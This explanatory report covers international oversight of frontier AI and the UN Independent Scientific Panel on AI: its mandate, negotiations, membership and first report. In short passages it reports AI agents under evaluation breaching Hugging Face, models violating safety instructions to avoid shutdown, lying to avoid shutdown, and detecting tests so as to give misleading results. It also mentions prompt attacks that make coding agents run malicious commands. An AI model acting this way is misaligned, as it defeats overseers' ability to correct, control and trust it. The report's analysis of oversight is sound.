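# International bodies for frontier AI oversight: standards bodies and the UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI

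## The four tasks of an international oversight body

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents built on them, which carry out long tasks on their own. Under international oversight, states would jointly find out what these systems can do, agree on how developers should test and secure them, and check that developers keep to the agreement. Only a small part of this exists. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel), a group of 40 experts, assesses evidence but cannot make rules. A body to set common safety standards for frontier AI is still only a proposal, with several competing versions.

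A few companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier models, mostly because training one takes a great deal of money and enormous numbers of specialised chips. In its final report of 2024, the United Nations advisory body on AI expected the scarcity of computing power to remain a "formidable barrier" to wider participation. Most governments therefore have to deal with systems they did not help build. However, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, told Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that risks also arise far from the frontier, wherever people deploy AI without adequate safeguards.

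### Where the distinctions come from

In spring 2023 three cofounders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts", modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon supported the idea, according to *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The comparison leaves open whether the new agency should write rules, inspect laboratories or punish anyone, and a government might accept the first but refuse the other two.

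*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight functions that an international body might perform, from supporting safety research to controlling inputs such as chips. It groups these into four possible institutions: a commission to build expert consensus, a governance organisation to set standards and possibly monitor compliance, a collaborative to spread access to the technology, and a joint project for safety research. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals and sorts them into seven models. It separates scientific consensus-building from political norm-setting, and treats the enforcement of standards or restrictions as another separate model. In December 2023, the UN's advisers proposed a similar list of seven functions in an interim report, announced in *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial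 intelligence in universal principles* (United Nations, 2023).

Some of these functions concern research or the sharing of benefits. The rest are four oversight tasks: assessing evidence, setting standards, verifying and enforcing. Ho and colleagues put standards and monitoring into one organisation, but it is useful to keep them separate because a state that is willing to help write a standard may still refuse inspections.

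### What each task asks of states

Assessing evidence means judging what existing research shows, without making rules or inspecting anyone. The work needs money, access to research and enough independence that governments believe the result. States give up little beyond the ability to claim that the facts are unknown. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does this work for the climate. Scientists write its reports, and government representatives approve the summaries. All governments then recognise the findings as a factual basis, according to cash.ch's *Weltklimarat kann weiterarbeiten*.

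Governments can still influence a body with so mild a task. The IPCC's members agreed on its 2027 budget only on 4 December 2026, after months of dispute, and postponed deciding when the current cycle's main reports will appear, according to Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026). In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes a tension between governments, which want assessments attuned to political realities, and scientists, who need freedom from political influence to produce credible ones. Assessing AI is also difficult because the available evidence is limited. A recent IPCC assessment drew on 14,000 papers, according to Ho and colleagues, who found relatively little research on the risks of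 advanced AI. Maas and Villalobos report the objection that AI companies hold much of the relevant data and restrict access to it.

A standard is an agreed written specification of how to measure something, test it or make it safe. Writing one takes technical staff and a procedure that regulators and companies accept as fair. States give up some freedom to run their own tests on their own timetable. How much they give up depends on whether a law later makes the standard compulsory. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) develops common norms for air travel, which national aviation authorities then apply. The UN advisory body called ICAO an imperfect analogy for AI, because aviation technology is well established and its civilian uses are easy to tell from its military ones, which is not true of general-purpose AI. Ho and colleagues warned in 2023 that international standard-setting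 tends to be slow, while models that had counted as "frontier" a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. A specification that takes years to negotiate may therefore describe systems that are no longer in use.

Verification means checking whether another party's statements about its AI systems or its compliance are true. It requires access, which can range from documents to data centres or the models themselves, so states must give up some secrecy. The usual example is the IAEA's inspections of nuclear sites. Ho and colleagues describe a scale of intrusiveness. At the low end, states report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate. Further up, bodies such as ICAO and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering, examine whether a country has adopted the right regulations and, in some cases, whether it enforces them.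 At the high end, inspectors would look for large data centres and visit them. More intrusive checks are harder to agree on, because states fear both that rivals will cheat undetected and that inspectors will pass secrets to an adversary.

Experts disagree about how far the nuclear comparison holds. The advisory body observed that the IAEA's founding bargain concerned weapons that are expensive to build and hard to hide, and it expected weaponised AI to be neither. Ho and colleagues thought major AI projects might be easier to track because advanced AI depends on large amounts of computing. Both can be right, because a training run that fills a data centre leaves physical traces, whereas someone who misuses a finished model may leave hardly any.

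Enforcing a rule means penalizing whoever breaks it. This takes legal authority and some means of pressure, and it requires states to give up final authority over their own companies. The UN Security Council can order sanctions that every UN member must apply, but any of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto them. The Council could therefore hardly act against a frontier developer without the consent of its host government.

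Restricting market access is another route. Ho and colleagues point out that states bar flights from jurisdictions that lack ICAO certification, and could restrict imports of AI from uncertified countries in the same way. President Emmanuel Macron of France made a similar argument in a video message to the Bridgetown summit on AI safety, which the UN and Barbados hosted in November 2026. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that he said companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, a declaration backed by 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, before they gain access to markets. Such pressure works only if developers depend on the market they would lose.

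### What resolutions, treaties and standards can oblige anyone to do

A body can perform only the tasks that its founding instrument allows. The UN General Assembly, where all 193 member states sit, can pass a resolution to create a body, give it work and instruct the Secretary-General to support it, but its resolutions are mostly recommendations to states. The verbs in resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), reflect this difference. The Assembly "establishes" the Panel and "decides" to convene the Global Dialogue, a yearly UN meeting on AI governance at which the Panel presents its report. It "requests" the Secretary-General to recommend the Panel's members. It only "encourages" governments and companies in a position to do so to support the two bodies through voluntary contributions. No state took on a duty to change how it treats AI, which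 probably helps to explain why the Assembly could adopt the text without a vote.

A treaty generally binds only the states that join it. It can give inspectors a right of entry because each member has consented in advance, and it reaches companies through the laws that members then pass. Treaties can take a long time to develop. The advisory body traced the control of chemical weapons from the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which is most of a century. Negotiations can also fail. Ho and colleagues cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a case where negotiators failed to agree on verification.

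Voluntary standards can take effect more quickly. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, publishes standards that companies can choose whether to follow unless a law, a contract or a condition of sale requires them. A bank, for example, can require one in its next contract without waiting for a parliament to act. But ISO has no right to enter the premises of a company that ignores its standards.

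One kind of body therefore cannot simply grow into another. Even if all 40 members of the Panel voted to inspect laboratories, no laboratory would have to admit inspectors, and an amended General Assembly resolution would not change that. A standards body could certify developers that apply to it but would have no authority over those that don't. A treaty organisation could inspect, but only in states that had joined. Even the IAEA, which has both a treaty and inspectors, reports breaches to the Security Council, which decides whether to impose sanctions. One partial exception is the FATF, which the advisory body cited as managing compliance without a treaty. Many states that are not full members follow its standards because they see an advantage in doing so.

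The outcome of the Bridgetown summit has less legal weight than any of these instruments. At the summit, Guterres urged member states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The elements allAfrica lists include common approaches to testing, standards, transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models. These cover standard-setting and at least some verification, but nothing on the list covers what should happen to a developer that fails the evaluation. The hosts' closing declaration is a political appeal without firm funding, and the Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

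### When an expert panel calls a model dangerous

If the Panel concluded that a California company's model was dangerous, who would have to act?

The case is plausible. On 21 September 2026, the Panel published a brief on an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Panel found that people's success in stopping this incident does not guarantee that they can reliably keep AI agents under control. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

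The Panel could do nothing further, since its mandate is to be "policy-relevant but non‑prescriptive". The Secretary-General could bring the matter to the Security Council, which could act if it found a threat to international peace and no permanent member used its veto. The General Assembly could recommend a response. The US government could intervene under American law, which would also determine whether it had to. The company could withdraw the model voluntarily. The Panel's finding does not legally oblige any of these actors to respond. Nighat Dad, who has served on the Panel, says in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that only a handful of AI companies, and the governments of the countries where they are based, can apply the brakes.

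Some international lawyers would dispute this conclusion. Maas and Villalobos describe a school of thought in which existing law, including the doctrine that states are responsible for their wrongful acts, already covers AI. Under that view, a government that knowingly let a dangerous system harm neighbouring countries might have a legal duty to them. The argument has some merit, but the duty would come from general law, and no institution is responsible for deciding when a finding by the Panel triggers it.

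A treaty could require governments to review their policies in light of the science. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer has a scientific assessment panel, and its parties must review their controls against the available science at least every four years, though they remain free to disagree about what to do. For AI, the nearest equivalent is a passage in the advisory body's final report. The advisory body found that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers of verification and enforcement, but it named developments that might change that assessment, including the prospect of "uncontrollable or uncontainable AI systems". The Panel's September brief is directly relevant to that threshold. However, the report only makes recommendations, and the advisory body left any decision to begin a formal process to the member states.

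A small country has one option that doesn't require UN approval. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed at Bridgetown that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a frontier developer's models in an emergency, and wanted this to be a condition of the sale. She also thought that a laboratory should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank. The switch would help against a system that Barbados had bought, but Barbados would need another state's cooperation to stop an agent attacking from a server abroad.

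### From the advisory body to Bridgetown

- 26 October 2023: Guterres convenes an advisory body of 39 people from 33 countries, as the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* records.
- 21 December 2023: The advisory body publishes its interim report.
- 22 September 2024: Days after the final report, the General Assembly adopts the Global Digital Compact and agrees to create the Panel and the Global Dialogue.
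- 26 August 2025: The UN General Assembly adopts resolution 79/325, which establishes both.
- 3 March 2026: The Panel holds its first meeting, in New York.
- 1 July 2026: The Panel releases its preliminary report, days before the first Global Dialogue in Geneva, as Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reported.
- 21 September 2026: The Panel publishes its brief on the Hugging Face breach.
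- 23 November 2026: The Bridgetown summit ends with the call for a framework on AI risks.

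## The mandate of the UN Scientific Panel and its limits

Resolution 79/325, the Panel's founding text, has four pages and twelve numbered paragraphs, which governments took about six months to negotiate. Tony Oweke, the developing countries' negotiator, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that governments could not agree on detailed operating principles and adopted a vague text out of expediency. The resolution therefore sets some firm limits on the Panel but leaves other matters, such as how forty experts should settle a disagreement, to the members.

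### What the resolution permits and rules out

The most important words in the Panel's mandate are "synthesizing and analysing existing research", which allow it to compare studies, judge which are sound and identify what has not been studied. It cannot run its own tests on a model, and the UN General Assembly resolution does not entitle it to documents or data from companies or governments. The mandate is not limited to published research, so the Panel could probably use unpublished results that a laboratory volunteered. The resolution also lets the Panel consult outside experts informally, which seems the most likely way for it to receive such results.

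Negotiators narrowed this clause early. On 28 February 2025 the diplomats from Costa Rica and Spain who led the talks circulated an outline (United Nations, 2025) in which the Panel would assess AI's capabilities, opportunities, impacts and risks. The zero draft of 19 March kept capabilities and added that the Panel would identify "capacity building gaps and model biases". In its comments on that draft, the International Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, proposed "a clear reference that the Panel does not conduct new research" (ICC, 2025). By June the draft referred to existing research and no longer mentioned capabilities or model biases. The drafts do not show whether the lobby's comment caused the change. In practice the Panel still studies capabilities, because it is hard to assess a system's risks without examining what it can do.

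The Panel must give the UN one summary report a year and may add thematic briefs when it sees a need. Its work must be non-prescriptive, so it could report that existing tests fail to detect a certain dangerous ability, but it could not advise governments to keep models with that ability off the market. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel, defended this limit before the General Assembly on 19 June 2026, saying that a panel that made recommendations would quickly become politicised (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026, automatic transcript). China's delegate, speaking after him, still hoped that the report's recommendations would be "practical, effective, and actionable", while India wanted the Panel to avoid policy prescription altogether.

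The forty members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and the resolution gives governments no means of recalling them. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep these disclosures up to date. The resolution does not require anyone to publish them. UN employees cannot join. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one.

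The Secretary-General must provide staff for the Panel "within existing resources and mandates". This means the Assembly gave the Panel no new money, so costs such as travel largely depend on voluntary contributions from states, companies, foundations and other donors. These contributions must be publicly disclosed.

### The Global Dialogue's rules and calendar

The Global Dialogue has equally modest powers. It meets once a year for up to two days alongside an existing UN meeting, alternating between Geneva and New York. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups take part. The agenda has a plenary with a segment for senior government representatives, a presentation by the Panel, and thematic discussions on subjects ranging from safe and trustworthy systems to open-source models. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each session, again one from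 a developed and one from a developing country. They choose the main topics and write a summary. The resolution does not call for participants to vote on anything.

The UN launched the Dialogue in New York on 25 September 2025. El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first full session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside the AI for Good summit of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. The second session takes place in New York in 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology. Its co-chairs must also consult governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance", which will feed into a review of the 2024 Global Digital Compact.

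### What governments bargained over

Three UN General Assembly drafts from the summer of 2025, all titled *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, show where governments disagreed. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) traces the negotiations and is the source for the drafts' dates.

| Issue | Revision 2 (4 June) | Revision 3 (24 June) | Revision 4 (17 July) | Final text (26 August) |
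|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI | Only the Compact described as non-military | The resolution "focuses on" non-military AI | Limit extends to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue | As in revision 4 |
| Members' interests | Disclosure encouraged | Disclosure required | Disclosure required | Disclosure required |
| Cap on members | None | Two per nationality | Two per affiliation | Two per nationality or affiliation |
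| Nominations by states | Due consideration | Due consideration | No mention | Due consideration |
| Political follow-up | A chapter on AI governance in the Compact's review | A separate resolution on AI governance | A negotiated declaration | Consultations on "common understandings" |
| Review of the Panel | "Shall" take place | "May" take place | "May" take place | "May" take place |

The military exclusion widened with each of these drafts. In the second revision, "non-military domain" described only the Compact, so it did not limit the Panel's subject matter. Three weeks later, in the third revision, the UN General Assembly's negotiators applied the phrase to the resolution itself and added that the resolution did not cover the development or use of AI for military purposes. The Panel might still have argued that a limit on the resolution did not limit its choice of topics. The fourth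 revision ruled out that argument by extending the limit to the "activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and the UN General Assembly kept this wording in the final text. The drafts do not identify the states that asked for it.

The boundary between military and civilian uses is hard to draw for general-purpose models, because a model that finds security flaws for a bank can also find them for an army. At the June session, Russia asked the Panel to consider only non-military uses. Bengio agreed that military applications fall outside the mandate, but pointed out that criminals and terrorists could use the same cyber capabilities, and said he expected the Panel to cover that danger. His reading lets the Panel cover most kinds of misuse, but not what armed forces do with frontier AI, which is probably what rival governments most want to know about each other.

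The provisions for political follow-up became weaker during the talks. The third revision included a plan for a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, which CADE describes as a contentious point. The fourth revision replaced the resolution with a declaration, and the final text includes only a request for consultations. The Panel will therefore report to a process that may produce only a set of shared priorities.

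Governments also disagreed about their own influence over the Panel. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted a light link through which governments could give administrative guidance, and a larger role in nominating experts. Western and other rich countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. As a compromise, the final text lets states nominate candidates, whom the Secretary-General must consider, but he draws up the list. After the adoption, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the European Union stressed that it had consistently put scientific independence first. The developing countries said they had shown "considerable flexibility" and warned others not to mistake this for giving up their priorities.

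### How the Assembly appointed the members

The UN invited applications between 25 September and 31 October 2025. The post is unpaid, as stated in the UN's *Open Call for Candidates*, but more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to its *FAQ*. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that three UN bodies, the ITU, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, reviewed the candidates. He then recommended 19 women and 21 men.

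On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed all forty members by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States, which had requested the recorded vote, voted against, as did Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 of the 193 member states did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*.

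The US representative objected on grounds of sovereignty. According to the official UN summary, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, she called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will shape economic and strategic competition. The Panel cannot regulate anything, so this misdescribes its mandate. But a government could reasonably expect an official UN assessment to be used later to argue for rules.

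Ukraine's representative supported the Panel but abstained because of "serious reservations" about the expert whom Russia had nominated, citing the expert's links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. The Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, is a managing director at Sberbank. The summary does not include reasons for Paraguay's vote or Tunisia's abstention.

Six months earlier, in August 2025, the United States had let the founding resolution pass without a vote, although it could easily have forced one. At the same meeting, it requested a vote on a text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and was the only country to vote against it.

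### Four seats for the two leading countries

The two American members are Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota, who works on AI for scientific discovery, and Martha Palmer of the University of Colorado Boulder, a computer scientist and linguist, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*. The two Chinese members are Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud computing business and now directs Zhejiang Lab, and Song Haitao. Song is president of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, according to newpages.asia's *UN appoints AI scientific panel members, 2 Chinese scientists selected*.

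The United States and China dominate frontier AI, but their citizens hold only four of the panel's forty seats, two each. Germany also has two members, and every other country represented has one.

However, the nationality cap doesn't take account of where members work. Ten members, a quarter of the Panel, have their main post at an American university or an American-owned company, and eight of them are citizens of other countries. They include a French researcher at Google DeepMind, a German at Meta, an Ethiopian at Microsoft and an Italian at Salesforce. A separate cap on affiliation limits each employer to two members, and Princeton University has reached that limit. Only Wang and Song list a Chinese employer. The nationality cap therefore restricts China considerably more than it restricts the United States.

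The cap on members from any one country probably leaves the Panel with less first-hand knowledge, because relatively few people have helped to train a frontier model and most of them work for a handful of companies. But more American or Chinese seats would not have solved the problem of secrecy, since employees who join in a personal capacity have no right to share their employers' unpublished results. Extra seats for those two countries might also have made the findings less credible to the other 191 governments, many of which want an assessment that the leading AI powers did not write.

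Nor does having a citizen on the Panel commit a government to anything. The United States voted against a list that included two Americans.

### Why governments do not approve the Panel's reports

All IPCC member governments meet in a plenary. According to Oweke, they help define the questions and review the drafts. The plenary also sets the rules for handling conflicts of interest, preparing reports and making decisions. Governments approve the summary line by line, which *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) describes as the IPCC's sharpest independence problem. Co-author Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the AI Panel.

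The AI Panel has no plenary of governments. Its members choose the topics and approve the text, and the United Nations states that the Panel's findings are not subject to UN review. In Madrid in April 2026, the members agreed on a procedure for disagreement. At the end of drafting, each member reads the whole report and either signs off or records an objection, which the report includes. A single member therefore cannot block the report. Bengio told the Assembly that no member had recorded an objection to the first report.

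The arrangement makes the Panel much faster than the IPCC, whose assessment cycle takes six to seven years, and the equivalent body for biodiversity, which takes about three. The AI Panel went from appointment to a preliminary report in less than five months. Speed matters a great deal because a cycle as long as the IPCC's would span several generations of frontier models. But the long cycles give outside scientists time to check the drafts. Oweke notes that the Panel's thematic briefs, which it can issue between annual reports, receive less scientific scrutiny than the reports themselves.

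The Panel is independent of governments, and diplomats did not water down its report, but the scientists' need to reach consensus may have weakened it. Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel laureate who co-chairs the Panel with Bengio, told the Assembly that when forty scientists have to agree, "you build toward the center". She called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

The Panel loses government commitment to its findings. A government that has approved a sentence about global warming cannot easily dispute it in the next round of climate talks. Governments can comment at up to two AI Panel sessions a year, but nobody asks them to accept a finding. The United States can therefore dismiss the Panel's conclusions without contradicting anything it has signed. Dozens of delegations spoke at the June session, but the transcript contains no American speaker.

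The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a middle course, in which an Advisory Council could amend the report's language by a two-thirds majority for each change. The council would approve the final version by consensus or, failing that, by the same majority. This was meant to win political support without giving any single objector a veto. The resolution does not include such a council. One probably would not have secured the support that matters most for frontier AI, because a government that is outvoted on a sentence has little more reason to accept it than if it had never been consulted.

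### Unpublished data, missing money and a wide remit

A fair criticism of the Panel is that it depends on research that others choose to do and publish. Bengio himself described an "evidence gap" to the Assembly: studies of AI's effects take months or years, while companies release new systems without waiting for them. He said governments should accept the uncertainty and weigh the stakes, as they do with other risks. This is sensible advice for governments, but it does not give the Panel more data. Tucker and colleagues add that the Panel relies heavily on evidence from developers, even though it warns about developers assessing their own systems. The best reply is that no Assembly resolution could have forced a company to disclose its data. The Panel can still ask for information and identify the questions that outsiders cannot answer without company data.

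The objection about money is harder to answer. By July 2026 the Panel had named its donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with roots in the technology industry. Tucker and colleagues found no amounts, conditions or breakdown between cash and in-kind support, though they add that this is not evidence of capture. But the resolution requires contributions to be public "in the interest of full transparency", and a list of names barely meets that requirement. The Panel also depends on donors. In his June briefing, Bengio credited the in-person meeting in Madrid with getting the first report done on time, then asked governments to pay for more such meetings. Tucker and colleagues recommend pooling the contributions so that no donor can be linked to a particular output.

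They also want a clear separation between the scientists and the secretariat. Oweke recalls that governments wanted several UN agencies to share the secretariat's work, rather than leaving it to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies alone, because UN agencies compete for mandates and donors. That office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from the ITU and UNESCO. The United Nations replies that the secretariat supports the Panel at its request and does not direct its scientific work.

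Members' own interests raise a similar question. Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a large American technology company. In the June session, the European Union asked how the Panel would keep members' employers out of its internal deliberations. Ressa listed continuing disclosure, confidentiality arrangements and strict limits on who can attend meetings or see documents. These safeguards are reasonable, but outsiders cannot check them, since the Panel had not published its members' declarations of interest when Tucker and colleagues wrote. The European Medicines Agency keeps a searchable database of such declarations. The IPCC keeps them confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. The Panel could follow either example without a new mandate, because the resolution leaves the procedure open.

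Finally, the Panel's remit is very wide. It must cover the opportunities, risks and impacts of all non-military AI, and it has set up seven working groups on subjects from the science of AI to labour markets and child safety. Most members attend two or three meetings a week, unpaid. Governments keep adding requests. The European Union alone proposed nine topics for thematic briefs, and India wanted the Panel to give as much attention to AI's benefits for developing countries as to its risks. With so much to cover, the forty members have limited time for frontier models, which is a drawback for anyone who wants close oversight of those models. Tucker and colleagues make the opposite complaint, that the first report put frontier AI and catastrophic risk ahead of the harm that existing systems do.

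A panel with a narrower mandate would probably have done better work on frontier models, but it would have had much less to offer developing countries. Their representatives repeatedly asked for help with access, skills and infrastructure, and their votes made up a large part of the 117. A broad mandate seems to have been necessary to create the Panel within the UN at all.

The Assembly can revisit these choices at its 82nd session, when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in 2027. Under the final text, the Assembly "may" consider the Panel's continuation, so the Panel does not appear to expire if the Assembly takes no decision. A new resolution could give the Panel a regular budget or require members to publish their interests. It could also give governments the approval role that the Panel's designers left out, or close the Panel before its first members finish their terms on 11 February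 2029.

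## What the UN Panel has published and what its evidence rests on

The Panel's first two publications are a 58-page preliminary report, released on 1 July 2026, and a 21 September brief about a break-in by AI agents. For both, the Panel relied on other people's work, often done at the companies that build the systems. Hardly anyone outside those companies has seen the data behind some of the most important points.

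### How forty members agreed on a text

The members first met in March and had to finish before the Global Dialogue in early July. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) records one in-person meeting, which lasted three days, and more than 60 online meetings. Ressa told reporters at the launch that the writing took about a month and a half and that the figures run only through May, according to an automatic United Nations transcript.

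Ressa called the result "the minimum we all agree on", but the Panel claims less in its disclaimer. It says that the text represents a broad consensus and that each member is not expected to endorse every point. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "not unanimous". Readers therefore cannot tell which findings all forty members support.

The AI Panel writes that the field is advancing towards "ultimately, self-improving systems". It would have helped to attach a level of confidence to this claim, as the IPCC does for its main findings. At the launch, Bengio was much less sure, saying that companies' progress could stall as early as the next month or accelerate sharply, and that he was agnostic about which would happen.

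Disagreements between researchers are easier to find in the report, especially on the economy. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The Panel does not choose between growth forecasts, which range from a productivity gain of less than 1% over ten years to a scenario of full automation in which output rises tenfold and real wages fall sharply.

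### Findings in seven domains

The Panel divides its findings into seven domains. The table gives the main conclusion of each and one piece of evidence for it.

| Domain | Main conclusion | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Science and trajectories | AI is moving from producing text to acting on its own, and tests lag behind | Top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months |
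| Science, health, education and agriculture | Systems built for one task bring real gains where local conditions are right | AI helped to screen over 600,000 people in India for an eye disease |
| Economy | Gains are not automatic, and it is unclear who will receive them | Growth forecasts differ by an order of magnitude |
| Security, systems and environment | AI helps attackers and is itself a target | Attackers tricked coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts |
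| Human rights, information and democracy | AI can weaken the public's ability to tell true from false | In experiments, false claims persuaded people as well as true ones |
| Culture, autonomy and child safety | Most languages are poorly served, and children face greater risks | Abusers made sexualised deepfakes of an estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries |
| Management, governance and reliability | Rules are fragmented, and few people measure whether they work | Over 40 types of governance instrument exist |

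Ressa gave the press a shorter summary, saying that the pace is not slowing, power is concentrating and control is not guaranteed. These findings are also the most important for frontier AI.

The Panel reports that the best models now answer about 95% of the questions on GPQA Diamond, a doctoral-level science test, up from 36% in 2023. On FrontierMath, a mathematical reasoning test, the top score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. If that continues, agents will soon handle work that takes a human programmer days or weeks.

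Concentration is easier to measure. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15%, and the rest of the world had 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese institutions 35, and those elsewhere 13. Private companies produced 91% of all notable models. As a result, many decisions about safeguards and the release of new capabilities "sit inside private firms". The figures on computing power miss any clusters that a company or government has kept secret.

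The Panel finds that nobody has a reliable method of keeping highly autonomous systems under control. In laboratory experiments, AI systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading models are also getting better at recognising when someone is testing them, and can then produce misleading results. This last finding is probably the most important for anyone writing a safety standard, because standards rely on tests and a model that passes a test may behave differently in use.

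### How much comes from the developers

The Panel acknowledges that it depends on developers. It notes that the companies under evaluation largely design the safety tests, and that government experts mostly see the results developers choose to share. But the Panel often has to cite the same companies. For example, its account of how AI systems found old flaws in widely used software cites a project announcement by Anthropic, which developed one of the models, and a blog post by engineers at Mozilla, who had used the model on their Firefox browser. Readers have to trust Anthropic for much of this account, but Mozilla's part is fairly strong evidence because its engineers had to fix the flaws, and security fixes rose from 20 or 30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026.

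Some findings avoid this weakness. The Panel took many of its figures on the pace of progress from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, and METR, a non-profit organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. The evidence on deception also comes partly from outside researchers, but some of it is old. The Panel cites a survey published in 2024 for its statement that models have lied and cheated to avoid being shut down, and that survey can only describe systems several generations behind those of 2026.

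Most studies of AI's effects come from rich, English-speaking countries, and the Panel warns that policies based on them may not suit the places where two thirds of the world's workers live. It also admits that it cannot draw confident conclusions about several major questions, including how much AI would help a terrorist cause a pandemic.

The short deadline led to inconsistencies. According to the executive summary, over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but in the chapter on the economy, the share is roughly 60%, the starting year is 1940 and the figure applies only to the United States. Slips like this don't undermine the main findings, but a longer review by outside scientists would probably have caught them.

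### When clear evidence comes too late

The Panel's central concept is the "evidence dilemma": a government that acts on AI now has little scientific evidence to guide it, but if it waits until the science is clear, it may be too late to prevent the harm.

The evidence is late for several reasons. Research is slow, as Bengio had told the Assembly, and at the launch he said a study of AI's effect on jobs takes one or two years. Tests of the models themselves are faster but quickly lose their value. Some models have memorised the answers during training, and on a growing number of tests the best models score almost full marks, so the results no longer show which of them is more capable.

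Late evidence is a much bigger problem when nobody can undo the damage. If a chatbot gives bad tax advice, a regulator can wait for complaints and then order a correction. The Panel argues that AI differs from many other policy subjects partly because some mistakes may be irreversible. But acting early can also do harm, since a rule against a danger that never appears could delay a useful medical system for years. A government that recognizes this dilemma still has to judge which error would be worse.

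Bengio advised choosing policies that make sense whether progress stalls or accelerates. This helps sort proposals. Money for independent testing would be well spent in either case, whereas a ban on training larger models is hard to justify unless one expects rapid progress. But the dilemma remains, because the measures that would matter most if progress is fast tend to look wasteful if it is slow.

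The Panel calls the problem "serious but not insurmountable" and lists some remedies. Testers can have systems carry out realistic tasks instead of answering questions, researchers can examine what happens inside a model, and companies can track how a system behaves after release. Outsiders could do the first largely on their own, though it would cost more than an ordinary test. They would need the developer's help with the other two, because they cannot train a dishonesty detector on a closed model's internal workings without access, and developers have no common standard for sharing usage data.

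### The break-in at Hugging Face

When the Panel released its report on 1 July, its evidence of AI systems defying their instructions came largely from laboratory settings. A real-world case was already under way, but the companies involved had not yet disclosed it.

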